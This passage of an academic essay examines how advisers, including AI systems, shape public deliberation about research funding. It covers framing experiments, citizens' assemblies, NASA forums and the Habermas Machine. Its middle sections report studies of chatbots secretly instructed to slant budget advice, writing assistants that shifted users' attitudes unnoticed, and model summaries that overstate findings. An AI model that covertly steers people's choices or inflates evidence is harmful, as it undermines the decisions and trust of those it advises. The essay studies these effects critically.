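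In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

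Tversky and Kahneman explained this with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life saved or lost matters less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that saving *n* lives has the value √*n* and losing *n* lives has the value −√*n*. Saving 200 for sure is then worth 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 24.5 / 3 = 8.2, so people prefer the sure programme. Losing 400 for sure is worth −20, while a two-thirds chance of losing 600 is worth −16.3, so they prefer the gamble. The full theory also weights losses more than gains and adjusts the probabilities, but the diminishing value of each additional life is enough to reverse the choice.

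A research council might face the same choice between a modest improvement to an existing vaccine and a long shot at a much better one. An adviser can make the modest project look more attractive by describing both options in terms of lives saved, or favor the long shot by describing them in terms of the deaths that would remain.

The effect is real, but its size varies. In *Investigating variation in replicability* (2014), Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated the disease problem and other classic experiments with 36 samples totalling 6,344 people, and found the effect again, though it was distinctly smaller than in 1981. One suggested explanation for the effect was that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". In *Exactly* (2013), Joe and Leif of the blog Data Colada tested more precise wording and still found the effect.

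Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, asked 1,000 Americans in autumn 2020 to imagine setting COVID policy for their state, and found a gap of only about 5 percentage points, which could be chance. His "lives saved" version repeated the figure of 600, which may have made it easier to see that the two options were equal on average. Most other replications during the pandemic found the effect, though none found one as large as the original.

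Professional experience doesn't seem to remove the framing effect. Gaines cites Kahneman's recollection that the framing of the disease problem swayed public-health officials too. In an experiment published in 1989, subtle changes in the frame of reference strongly affected how 110 engineers, scientists and managers at an international engineering firm decided on R&D funding. Their task was much closer to a research council's than the disease problem is.

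Klein and colleagues also reproduced an effect of the words "allow" and "forbid". In the original survey, reported in 1941, 62% of Americans said no when asked whether their country should allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said yes when asked whether it should forbid them. Kitcher's deliberators must set moral limits on research, so an adviser who asks whether to allow a type of embryo experiment may get a stricter limit than one who asks whether to forbid it.

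Tversky and Kahneman report an unpublished study by Paul Slovic and colleagues about a hypothetical vaccine that would cut the risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. People found the vaccine less attractive when they read that it worked in half of all cases than when they read that it gave full protection against one of two equally common strains. The reduction in risk is the same, but the second description lets people feel they have eliminated a danger.

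### Emphasis and conversation

Two accurate descriptions of the same research can give different reasons to pursue it. One adviser might present battery research as a way to cut emissions, and another as a way to bring electricity to remote villages. Each adviser leaves out the other's reason, much as the champions of the Human Genome Project talked about cures and left out genetic tests.

Emphasis isn't necessarily a trick, since someone who wants the battery more after hearing about the villages may have learned a good reason to want it. Druckman (2001) reviewed the evidence on framing and concluded that, apart from some isolated cases of incompetence, citizens use frames in a competent and well-reasoned way.

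Whom people talk to afterwards also matters, because Kitcher's deliberators explain their wishes to one another before they agree on a list. James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson tested this in *Framing and Deliberation* (2003). Participants read an article about campaign-finance reform that emphasised either free speech or the influence of special interests, and some then discussed the issue in small groups. Discussion did not reduce the article's effect in groups where everyone had read the same version, but it eliminated the effect in groups that included readers of both. They also found that the effects tended to be short-lived.

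Druckman's *Political Preference Formation* (2004) similarly tested equivalent wordings, including those of the disease problem. Framing effects were much weaker among people who also received the opposite wording, or who talked with others who had read it.

This is encouraging for Kitcher, but only if the deliberators have heard different things. If one adviser briefs all of them, they resemble the groups whose members had read the same article, and even a long and respectful discussion may not counteract the adviser's emphasis. The experiments were also about political opinions and short hypothetical choices. A deliberator who knows nothing about dark matter may be unable to offer an opposing description, even if the others are willing to listen.

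### Order, grouping and weak comparisons

Whoever lists the projects has to put them in some order. In *It's Good to Be First* (2017), Daniel Feenberg and colleagues studied the effect of order using a weekly email that lists new economics papers in an order that depends on chance. People were about 30% more likely to view, download and cite the paper at the top. A funding panel would presumably read its list more carefully than subscribers read an email, but it may have to get through hundreds of proposals.

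The order of questions also affects the answers. Klein and colleagues reproduced an old finding that people are more willing to admit a rival country's reporters if they are first asked whether that country should admit reporters from their own. A council might likewise be more willing to pay for sharing its data with foreign laboratories if the adviser first asks whether those laboratories should share theirs.

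An adviser can also influence a decision by choosing which options people consider together. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices at once. Most preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of $1,000, and most preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. The 73% who made both of these choices had accepted a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair of choices offers a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better in every respect, but only 3% picked it. When another 86 people were shown the two pairs with the amounts already combined, all of them chose the better one.

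A council that votes on its health budget in March and its physics budget in June can make the same mistake. It may choose safe projects in one field and risky ones in the other, a combination it would have rejected if it had considered both decisions together. Kitcher's arbitrator avoids this by comparing ways of dividing the whole budget.

A weak alternative can make a project look better by comparison. Suppose the adviser adds a second vaccine project with the same cost and benefits as the first but a lower chance of success, 0.20. It scores 12, so the arbitrator will never fund it. But the original vaccine project is now plainly better than another option on the list, an advantage that neither the battery nor the dark-matter study has. Joel Huber and colleagues found in 1982 that adding an inferior product of this kind led more people to choose the product it resembled. Shane Frederick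 and colleagues found in 2014 that the effect mostly appears when people see every feature as a number, and often vanishes when they see pictures or read ordinary descriptions. The effect is therefore more likely when the adviser presents a table of costs and probabilities than when the adviser describes the projects in conversation.

### AI advisers with a slant

The best evidence on AI advisers and public money comes from Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They recruited 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, and asked each to act as a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Participants sent a first allocation to a chatbot for feedback, discussed it and then made a final allocation. Fisher and colleagues had secretly instructed some chatbots to take a liberal or conservative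 position.

| Average change in share of budget | Democrats with conservative chatbot | Republicans with liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 points | +5.0 points |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Four of these eight changes clearly differed from those seen with a neutral chatbot: the two for education, Democrats' spending on veterans and Republicans' spending on safety. The largest would move 6.6 million of a 100 million budget, after conversations that averaged about five exchanges.

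Fisher and colleagues found that all three versions of the chatbot used much the same persuasive techniques, such as appeals to values and to authority, but emphasised different things. The conservative chatbot talked more about safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one more about a fairer society and vulnerable residents. This fits the idea that the difference in emphasis influenced participants, though the study can't prove it. The chatbots also gave direct feedback on the allocations, and 48% of participants asked for the chatbot's opinion, so some people may simply have followed a recommendation. The study used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now very old, and measured only immediate effects.

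AI can also influence people while they write, and Kitcher's deliberators might write drafts of their wish lists. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that tended to suggest text for one side. The assistant moved their writing toward that side, and their answers in a later survey moved the same way.

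In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published two further experiments, with 2,582 people in total, in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most people didn't notice the slant or its influence. The suggestions had more effect as autocomplete than as static text. According to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, attitudes shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text. A possible explanation, from *Reactive Writers* (2026), is that people with such an assistant spend less time recalling their own ideas and more time judging and developing the ones it presents.

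### When the question changes the AI's advice

An AI adviser with no deliberate slant can still give different advice depending on how a question is worded. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) compared language models' recommendations on 6,644 high-stakes decisions, each in a neutral, a gain and a loss version with the same probabilities. In 32% of cases, the gain and loss versions led to different recommendations. The most common change was from "uncertain" with the gain wording to "no" with the loss wording, followed by "yes" to "uncertain". These two made up about nine in ten changes, so random variation between answers can't explain most of them.

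More information doesn't reliably remove framing effects. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models could open up to four information cards before choosing between a safe option and a gamble. Even with cards, the gap between the gain and loss versions was within 10 percentage points in only 6 of 18 comparisons, and two models kept gaps of 28 to 66 points. The effect depends on the model. Another 2026 study, by Ge and colleagues, found that reasoning models were largely insensitive to gain-loss wording.

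An AI system may advise against the vaccine project if a ministry official asks how many patients the project would fail to help, but leave the option open if the official asks how many it would save. The deliberators see only the advice, so they may trust it as a second opinion even though the official's wording influenced it.

### Summaries that say too much

Deliberators can't read the papers behind each project, so they will often rely on AI summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for summaries that dropped a quantity or other limit from a result, changed it from past to present tense, or turned it into a recommendation. For instance, "the battery kept most of its charge in 12 test cells" might become "the battery keeps its charge".

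Broad conclusions of this kind appeared in 20 of 100 medical abstracts, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of those abstracts, and 89 of LLaMA 3.3 70B's. The Claude models' summaries stayed closer to the originals. Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries of full medical articles with summaries by human experts and found that the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high for the AI summaries.

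Prompting the models to avoid inaccuracies usually led to more broad conclusions. ChatGPT-4o's count rose from 65 to 80 and DeepSeek's from 46 to 87, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Using a setting that makes output less random worked better, cutting the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

A broad conclusion may be true, and Peters and Chin-Yee didn't check whether the evidence supported it. The models they tested also date from early 2025 or before. But stating a conclusion too broadly would give an adviser's favourite project an advantage even if nobody intended it. A deliberator who reads that a treatment works will probably want more research on it than one who reads that it helped 40 of 60 patients in one trial. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret claims without quantities differently, and suggests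 that models may be less sceptical of them.

Some of the certainty in an AI adviser's description of research is already in the abstracts it reads. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) tested one language model on a few journals and found that, at least in some fields, the model usually judged a paper's main result to be stronger from the abstract than from the discussion section. *SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may" and "suggest" had become 22.8% less common in machine-learning abstracts since researchers began using language models, while assertive words were about as common as before. Writing with AI may be removing these cautious words, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

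### Do warnings or knowledge help?

In the autocomplete experiments, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift in their attitudes. Scientific American quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying that "nothing helped".

Fisher and colleagues similarly found that a slanted chatbot influenced people who recognised its bias about as much as those who didn't. About 54% of the people who used it recognised the bias. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on warnings, because participants weren't randomly assigned to notice the bias and the groups were small.

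People who said they knew more about AI than most did somewhat better. The difference was clearest among Democrats discussing conservative topics. In the budget task it appeared only faintly, for one kind of spending in each party. Fisher and colleagues recommend AI education because of this result, but they also call it hypothesis-generating, and it is too weak for a research council to rely on.

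Knowing the subject may not help much either. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), people made 2,400 judgments about claims that an AI system had reworded, for example to sound emotional or prestigious. The wording affected how often people accepted false claims, but only among those who felt familiar with the topic.

Warnings may fail because they don't give people the information they need to correct for a bias. Someone who learns that a chatbot favours the vaccine still doesn't know how much to discount its description, or what the case for the battery would have been. Hearing the opposite description supplies that case, and it is the remedy that worked in Druckman's experiments.

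### If no description is neutral

One could reply that every adviser has to describe the projects somehow. *Reactive Writers* makes this point about AI assistants, which must choose some framings, examples and arguments even when their developers try to keep politics out.

Fisher and colleagues' neutral chatbot refused to take a side on 76% of the questions in a standard political test. Yet when participants asked it about two obscure topics that liberals tend to support, multifamily housing and a wildlife law from 1900, both Democrats and Republicans moved towards the liberal position. The facts themselves may have favoured that position, or the chatbot may have described them in a way that did.

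Giving both wordings doesn't guarantee a neutral result either. Gaines showed some participants the lives saved and the deaths together. These participants chose the sure option slightly more often than people who read either version alone, though one might have expected their rate to fall in between.

Some descriptions are still better than others, even though the objection is correct. A summary that replaces "helped 40 of 60 patients" with "works" loses information the deliberators need, so preferring the original isn't arbitrary. When two wordings are equivalent, an adviser can show both and say that they are equivalent. Emphasis is harder to handle, because no adviser can mention every reason to want a battery, and the important reasons would be hard to find in a list of two hundred.

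### Tutoring or manipulation

Kitcher needs a way to tell a tutor from a manipulator, because tutors, too, are supposed to change what people want. Truthfulness isn't enough, since an adviser can mislead people by carefully selecting true statements. Intention is also a poor guide. A scientist who is sincerely enthusiastic about vaccines may oversell them without meaning to, and it is unclear whether an AI system intends anything.

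One possible criterion is whether people would keep their new weights after learning what the adviser left out and how else the adviser could have described the project. This fits Kitcher's ideal, in which deliberators know everything relevant. But in the autocomplete experiments, people who learned about the bias afterwards did not go back to their earlier views, so people may keep their new weights only because the adviser's influence persists after disclosure.

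A better comparison is with similar people who hear the competing descriptions together from the start. A description then counts as manipulation to the extent that people weigh the options differently than they would have. It counts as tutoring to the extent that its effect would remain once they heard the alternatives.

Suppose the vaccine from the earlier example works against one of two equally common strains. The numbers here are invented. The adviser tells one group that the vaccine offers full protection against that strain. They give it a weight of 67, and it wins. A second group hears this and also that the vaccine would halve the overall risk, with half the group hearing each description first. They give it 61, so it scores 18.3 and the battery wins. The first group's extra six points, which put the vaccine ahead, depended on their not hearing the other description. By this criterion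 the adviser manipulated them, whether or not anyone meant to.

Suppose instead that the adviser explains that the disease often leaves children deaf, which few deliberators knew. The vaccine's weight again rises from 60 to 67. A comparison group hears the same fact, along with how many children it affects and the best case for the battery, and also settles on 67. The vaccine wins by the same margin as before, but this time the adviser has taught people something they still care about when they know the rest.

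The criterion measures the adviser's influence, not how much blame the adviser deserves. Its result also depends on who chooses the competing descriptions. If everyone involved trained on vaccines, the comparison group may never hear the best case for the battery, and a manipulative description will pass the test. The comparison group's 61 also isn't necessarily the right weight. Tversky and Kahneman admitted that it is hard to say whether people overvalue eliminating a risk or undervalue reducing one, and someone who has read both descriptions of the vaccine still has to decide that.

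## How advisers shaped real public deliberations

Real deliberations seldom include a second group that heard a different briefing, so it is hard to tell how much the briefing affected the outcome. But they often leave a record of who wrote the briefing, who chose the speakers and who shortened the list of options. One of the most detailed records comes from the Canadian province of British Columbia, which in 2004 asked a Citizens' Assembly of 160 randomly selected residents whether to change how it elects its legislature.

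Lang (2008), in *Agenda-setting in deliberative forums*, divides agenda power into control over which problems come up, which options are available and how people's views are combined. British Columbia's Assembly gives examples of all three. The government limited it to the question of how votes become seats, and the staff made several decisions about the options and the order of work.

### British Columbia's shortlist

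*But Is It for Real?* (Lang 2007) draws on interviews with about a third of the members and attendance at all but one of their weekend meetings. Most of those interviewed had not known that other electoral systems existed. Two political scientists, Ken Carty and Campbell Sharman, wrote and taught the members' course, with advice from colleagues at two local universities.

The final choice was between mixed member proportional (MMP) and the single transferable vote (STV). Under MMP, voters elect a local representative and also vote for a party, and extra members from party lists bring each party's share of seats closer to its share of votes. Under STV, districts are larger and each elects several representatives. Voters rank the candidates, so those from the same party compete with one another.

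| Stage | Reduction | Who shaped it |
|---|---|---|
| Written submissions | 1,603 submissions, each with a short summary | A research officer |
| Public hearings | 387 presenters cut to nine speakers | A committee of members, with staff help |
| Values | Eight cut to three | Members, using Carty's list |
| Electoral systems | Five families cut to two | Carty and the members |
| Choice between the two | 123 votes for STV, 31 for MMP | Members |

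Ratner, who observed the meetings, reports in *The BC Citizens' Assembly* that members almost always chose the three values at the top of Carty's list: local representation, proportionality and voter choice. The order of the list may have influenced them, but members had already singled out the same three values in a preliminary report about six months earlier, so Carty may have put their favourites first.

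The staff's ruling on the size of the legislature probably mattered more. The legislature had 79 seats, and the Assembly's written mandate didn't say whether members could recommend more, but the staff told them they could not. With the total fixed, any seats given to party lists would reduce the number of local representatives. The MMP system members sketched gave 40% of the seats to lists, which would have left about 47 local districts and made the average one about two-thirds larger. This was a serious drawback in a province whose two largest districts each covered more than 160,000 square kilometres. Districts would have grown under STV too, but all their representatives would have been local.

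The staff also recommended designing STV first. It required only about five decisions, compared with fifteen or sixteen for MMP, and they thought members would succeed more easily. Members built their STV system in a weekend and went home pleased. At the next meeting they struggled with MMP and left several parts undecided. The chair, Jack Blaney, said these were technical matters that could wait until the group had chosen MMP, so members compared a finished system with an unfinished one. According to Ratner, Blaney later said that "the process would have been flawless" if they had worked out MMP as fully as STV.

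### Did the staff choose the winner?

Some critics concluded that the staff had led the Assembly to STV, and several members told Lang that the seat limit had probably biased the decision toward it. But at least 47 of the 123 people who voted for STV would have had to switch for MMP to win.

*Designing Deliberative Democracy* (Snider, 2008), a review of a book about the Assembly, places the big shift from MMP to STV in the summer of 2004, when the Assembly was not meeting but members were debating on a private website. If this date is right, the order in which members designed the two systems that autumn can't explain the shift. The seat limit might, because members were already complaining in June that it hampered MMP.

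Members also had their own reasons to prefer STV. Many disliked how political parties behaved, and STV gives voters more control over which of a party's candidates they elect. Their teachers had presented stable government as the main virtue of the existing system. Members objected that a stable majority could impose unpopular policies with no check from voters until the next election. Every small group ranked strong majority government as the least important value. Several facilitators dismissed the objection as "semantic", though Lang thought it was substantive.

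The Assembly chose STV against much outside advice. Several Canadian expert panels had recommended MMP, which was also the favourite at the public hearings, partly because of an organised campaign. Members tended to discount campaigners who couldn't answer detailed questions about the system they were promoting. Members also stood up to the staff. When somebody replaced "proportionality" with "fair electoral results" in a heading of the final report, they forced a vote and restored the word.

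They had less success with the format of the discussions. Small groups often had to report their top three preferences, so minority views could disappear before the full Assembly heard them. One member told Lang that the representation of women and Aboriginal people was pretty much a taboo subject.

Ratner interviewed 53 members after the Assembly ended. They were almost uniformly positive about the staff's integrity, although half or more thought parts of the mandate were too restrictive. Such interviews can show whether members felt manipulated, but members can't reliably report how they would have voted after a different course. Their stated values are also uncertain evidence because, as Snider points out, some members may have settled on a system first and then named the values that supported it.

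The closest comparison to British Columbia's assembly is Ontario's Citizens' Assembly of 2006 and 2007. Its members recommended mixed-member proportional representation (MMP) and expanding the legislature from 107 seats to 129. This fits the complaint about British Columbia's seat limit, but Ontario's assembly also had different teachers, members and political problems.

Newig's *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens' Assemblies?* reviewed 92 empirical studies of citizens' assemblies and similar bodies, and found substantial evidence that experts influence what participants recommend. Their influence was especially strong when time was short, when the subject was highly technical, or when organisers chose experts from a narrow range or without explaining how. Participants reinterpreted expert advice more independently when they had longer to deliberate and heard from experts who disagreed.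 Deliberations about research are often much shorter than British Columbia's Assembly, which had most of a year.

### One day on NASA's asteroid mission

In 2014 NASA was planning to put a small asteroid, or a piece of a larger one, into orbit around the moon for astronauts to study. It worked with ECAST, a network of universities, museums and policy groups, to hold one-day public forums in Phoenix and Boston that November. The 186 participants considered whether NASA should capture a small asteroid in an inflatable bag or pick up a boulder from a larger one.

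*Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues, 2015) reports that ECAST and NASA managers chose the forums' questions together. Staff at Boston's Museum of Science outlined the briefing papers and videos, and NASA managers reviewed the outlines. During the discussions, NASA experts answered participants' technical questions. ECAST took responsibility for the final content and limited the number of participants who were already active in space issues. Still, NASA paid for the forums and had a part in what participants were asked and told about its own mission.

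About 76% of participants voted for the boulder design. ASU News' *ASU-led partnership engages citizens in NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (2015) reports that NASA managers saw preliminary results before making their decision, and that NASA chose the boulder design in early 2015. NASA might have made the same choice without the forums. Participants were deciding how to carry out the mission, not whether to have one, and all the votes Tomblin and colleagues report were for one design or the other. NASA cancelled the mission in 2017, so doing neither was a real possibility.

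The order of the sessions may have increased support for the boulder option. Participants had spent the morning discussing how to protect the Earth from asteroids, and many then gave planetary defence as a reason for their choice. Tomblin and colleagues acknowledge that people might have voted differently if they had discussed the mission earlier in the day. The organisers could have tested this by having half the tables discuss the topics in the opposite order.

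In a New Haven public deliberation described in a 2010 paper, Cynthia Farrar and colleagues had half the participants discuss an airport expansion first and then the sharing of tax revenue between towns. The other half discussed the topics in reverse order. The discussions had only a slight effect on opinions about the airport, a prominent local issue, but a much larger effect on opinions about revenue sharing, which few people had thought about. Most research proposals are probably more like revenue sharing. However, the experiment varied the order of the topics, not the content of the briefing.

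The same briefing led to quite different results at the NASA forums. In Boston 90.7% of participants chose the boulder, but in Phoenix 62.4% did. Differences in the participants' values, the facilitators or the experts' answers may explain the gap. The briefing could still have had a large effect, since it might have moved both groups towards the boulder by the same amount.

In the session on Mars, the way the organisers divided the options may have decided which one won. They offered a mission to orbit Mars with robots on the surface, a short human landing, and a permanent settlement. The orbital mission received 48% of the vote, the settlement 35.2% and the short landing 16.8%. The two options that put people on the surface therefore received 52% between them. If the organisers had first asked only whether to land people, landing might have won narrowly, or it might have lost because some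 supporters of a settlement may have preferred the orbital mission to a brief visit.

### What participants added to the briefing

The session on deflecting asteroids shows more clearly how participants used what they learned. They could choose more than one method, and the organisers changed the facts as the discussion went on. When a small asteroid had a 75% chance of hitting the Earth in four years, 56.8% supported a nuclear detonation. Support fell to 41.0% when the chance of impact was 25%, and rose to 85.8% when the chance was again 75% but the asteroid was 500 to 1,000 metres across. Participants were responding sensibly to the facts, as Kitcher would want, but this also means a wrong estimate from an adviser could have changed their choice.

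Participants also wrote down their reasons, in which Tomblin and colleagues found 28 kinds of concern. Eighteen of these went beyond the briefing. People worried, for instance, about a failed launch of a nuclear payload and about who would look after the public if a detonation went wrong. One suggested using rockets to push the asteroid aside, which was not one of the options. Several people feared that radioactive fragments would fall to Earth, although the organisers' material had explained that this was unlikely because the detonation would happen years before impact.

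Few people mentioned cost when the asteroid was four years away. Tomblin and colleagues note that the briefing contained little about the costs of the different methods and that nobody asked participants about them. They also suggest that people thought money should be a low priority in an emergency. Participants discussed cost more when they had 20 years to prepare, which supports the second explanation, but both could be true.

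### When participants know enough

Durán and Pirtle (2020), in *Epistemic Standards for Participatory Technology Assessment*, use well-ordered science to propose how informed participants in such forums should be. Pirtle was one of the agency's collaborators on the NASA project. Durán and Pirtle think participants should learn how a research question came to matter and which values lie behind it. After that, participants count as tutored if they feel able to deliberate, and they don't have to pass a test of technical knowledge.

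Durán and Pirtle applied this standard to transcripts of the Mars session. They identified 46 debates, more than half of them mainly about values, and found that extra facts generally did not settle disagreements. They criticised the briefing because it covered the difficulties of going to Mars but included little about how Mars had become a goal.

Asking for this history is a good idea because it makes an adviser explain why an option is on the list. But someone has to write the history, and NASA might write it differently from a critic of human spaceflight. Feeling ready to deliberate is a weaker test, because someone who has never heard of the battery may feel ready to choose the vaccine, and most people in the experiments with slanted writing assistants didn't notice the slant.

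The transcripts also give reason to be cautious about this test. Durán and Pirtle found no major requests for more information, but in one debate a woman suspected that planners had calculated the cost of a Mars mission and were too ashamed to reveal it. Other participants may not have noticed what was missing. Durán and Pirtle agree that the missing figures seemed to cause suspicion, and say that organisers should provide costs if the public wants them, though reliable estimates may not exist.

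### Questions from patients

NASA's participants worked from a list that other people had drawn up, whereas the James Lind Alliance, a British organisation founded in 2004, starts by asking patients, carers and clinicians what they want research to answer. A steering group that includes patients and clinicians sets the scope for each condition. After a public survey, staff and the steering group remove out-of-scope questions, merge similar ones, rewrite them so that researchers can study them, and check whether existing research has already answered them. A second survey shortens the list, and workshop participants agree on the top ten.

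Katherine Deane and colleagues reported the numbers for Parkinson's disease in 2014.

| Stage | What remained | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| First survey | 4,100 responses | 1,000 people |
| Sorting and checking | 94 questions | The project team |
| Second survey | 26 questions | 475 people |
| Workshop | 10 priorities | 27 people |

The largest cut by far came before anyone ranked the questions. It is less drastic than it looks, because many questions overlap and some already have answers. But merging questions can change them. Suppose one patient asks why turning round makes her fall, and another asks which exercises improve balance. If the team combines these into a question about treatments that prevent falls, a trial of exercises fits it well, but a study of why turning is difficult may not. Patients at the workshop can then rank the new question highly without knowing that anyone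 asked about turning.

The project's scope also affects what can reach the top ten. Participants wanted a cure above all, but the project was about managing the disease, so Deane and colleagues recorded the cure as an overarching aspiration outside the ten priorities. They kept non-clinical researchers and employees of drug and device companies out of the ranking, which addresses one of Kitcher's worries about experts who have a stake in the result, but the people who sort the questions still have discretion.

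There is some evidence that the priorities still reflect patients' preferences after staff have sorted the responses. In 2015, Sally Crowe and colleagues compared priorities from the Alliance's projects with registered clinical trials. Drugs made up 18% of the treatments mentioned in the priorities, 37% of those in non-commercial trials and 86% of those in commercial trials. If staff had just turned patients' questions into the research that scientists were already doing, the figures would have been much closer. The comparison can't show whether the original responses mentioned drugs even less often.

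### From 11,700 questions to 25 routes

In 2015 the organisers of the Dutch National Research Agenda asked the public what science should investigate, in any field, and received about 11,700 questions from individuals and organisations. Experts helped to group these into 140 broad questions, and the organisers then drew up 25 "routes" that connected questions from different fields. If every submission had been included, each broad question would have represented about 84 submissions on average, and each route about 470.

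This comes closer than the NASA forums to Kitcher's idea of considering all the broad directions of research together. But a question can lose its meaning when it is grouped with others. If somebody asks for a cheap battery that works in remote villages, and the organisers place the request under a route on energy, that route may attract plenty of money without any of it going to the battery. Whoever writes the call for research proposals has to decide what the public's question meant, and may never have read the original.

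Schritt (2025), in *The Futures of Deliberative Democracy*, argues that the results of citizens' panels look tidy because organisers select and cluster contributions, moderate discussions and compress them into a short time. The Dutch agenda was much larger than a citizens' panel, but its organisers had to do similar work. A second team could test how much the result depended on their choices by grouping the same 11,700 questions without seeing the first team's list. If the two teams produced very different routes, the result would depend heavily on who did the grouping.

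### AI as organiser and mediator

Sorting thousands of submissions by hand is slow, so it is an obvious job for AI. In early 2025, residents of the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, were invited to share ideas about its next 25 years on Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. Nearly 8,000 contributed about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes. Volunteers screened the statements, and an AI tool from Google's Jigsaw unit grouped them by topic and summarised the results.

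Kentucky residents voted on individual statements, whereas the James Lind Alliance's participants rank questions after they have been merged. So anyone who doubts the AI's summary of the Kentucky results can compare it with the votes. But residents cast only about 130 votes each on average, so a typical participant judged around 3% of the ideas, and software chose which ones they saw. An idea could therefore be on the list without being shown to most of the people who might have supported it.

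AI can also draft the group's conclusions. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested one such system, the Habermas Machine, with British participants in 2024. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model then drafted several group statements, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. The system used a voting rule to pick the statement with the best predicted support. Participants criticised this statement, and the system revised it.

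Participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and outside judges rated the AI's statements clearer and better argued. None of the other cases directly compares AI with people doing the same job. But the participants' preference doesn't show that the AI's statements represented the group more accurately, because people may have liked a statement partly because it was well written or played down a disagreement. Tessler and colleagues did find signs that the revised statements reflected minority criticisms.

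The system does part of the job Kitcher gave to the arbitrator, since it combines people's preferences by a fixed rule. But the preferences are predictions, and a language model drafts the options. If none of the drafts mentions a point that half the group cares about, the voting rule can't add it. The participants can add it only if they notice it is missing when they read the statement.

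## Whether humans who choose from an AI's list still set the agenda

Participants in Tessler and colleagues' experiment had the final say on every statement the AI drafted, and a council that picks research projects from an AI's list has the final say on its budget. How much control the final say gives them depends on how much they know. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A board has formal authority over its company's plans, but if it approves whatever the managers propose, the managers have the real authority.

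### What the right to decide is worth

Aghion and Tirole model a principal and an agent who can carry out at most one of several projects, all of which look the same at first. In research policy, the deliberators are the principal and the adviser is the agent. The deliberators study the projects. With probability *E* they learn what every project is worth, and otherwise they learn nothing. The adviser learns the same with probability *e*. Informed deliberators choose their favourite project, and uninformed ones accept whatever the adviser proposes. The adviser's proposal therefore prevails with probability

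(1 − *E*)*e*.

If *E* is 0.1 and *e* is 0.9, this comes to 0.81. The deliberators make their own choice 10% of the time. In the other 9% of cases neither side knows anything, and no project goes ahead.

In this model, the deliberators follow the adviser because they expect to gain by it. On average, the adviser's favourite project gives them a share *α* of what their own favourite would, and *α* is above zero. Some of the other projects are bad enough that choosing blindly would be worse than choosing nothing. If the deliberators expected to lose by following the advice, they would reject it, and the adviser would have no real authority. The model also assumes that the adviser has preferences and that money can't change them.

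An adviser with a lot of real authority can therefore greatly benefit the deliberators. Suppose their favourite project is worth 20 points and *α* is 0.8. Without an adviser, they can expect 20 × 0.1 = 2 points. With one, they can expect 20 × (0.1 + 0.81 × 0.8), or about 15.0. If they also gave the adviser the right to decide, and both sides knew as much as before, they could still expect 14.6. Keeping formal authority therefore gains them only about 0.4 points, because it matters only when both sides are informed and want different projects.

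Better advice can also make deliberators study less. In the model, they study until learning a little more is no longer worth the effort, and learning is worth less if a good adviser would have led them to a decent project anyway. Suppose the effort required is such that *E* equals 1 − *αe*, with *α* still at 0.8. If the adviser is informed half the time, *E* is 0.6 and the adviser prevails in 20% of cases. If an AI system informed 90% of the time replaces the adviser, *E* falls to 0.28 and the AI prevails in 65% of cases. It would have prevailed in only 36% if the deliberators had kept studying as hard. They are still better off overall, so they have little reason to object.

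An adviser with interests of its own may not want the deliberators to learn more. Suppose the adviser gets a share *β* of its maximum benefit when the deliberators choose their favourite project. Aghion and Tirole show that the adviser gains from making it easier for the deliberators to study the projects only if *β* is greater than *e*, the probability that the adviser is informed. An adviser that is informed 90% of the time would therefore rather keep the deliberators ignorant unless their favourite project gives it more than 90% of the benefit it would get from its own favourite.

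Uninformed deliberators sometimes still have some power. If they know that some projects would harm them, they can refuse every proposal until the adviser proves that it wouldn't harm them. This works only when they can check the proof. A council can check whether a vaccine trial has a safety plan much more easily than whether the adviser left a battery project off the list.

The model fits research advice imperfectly, because its deliberators know either everything or nothing. Kitcher's deliberators may never have heard of the battery, but they know better than any adviser how much they would like electricity in remote villages. An adviser who gives them a list also makes several proposals instead of one. If the descriptions let them tell the vaccine, the battery and the dark-matter study apart, they have real authority over which to fund, though the adviser also has real authority over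 which three they consider.

### Answering for the choice

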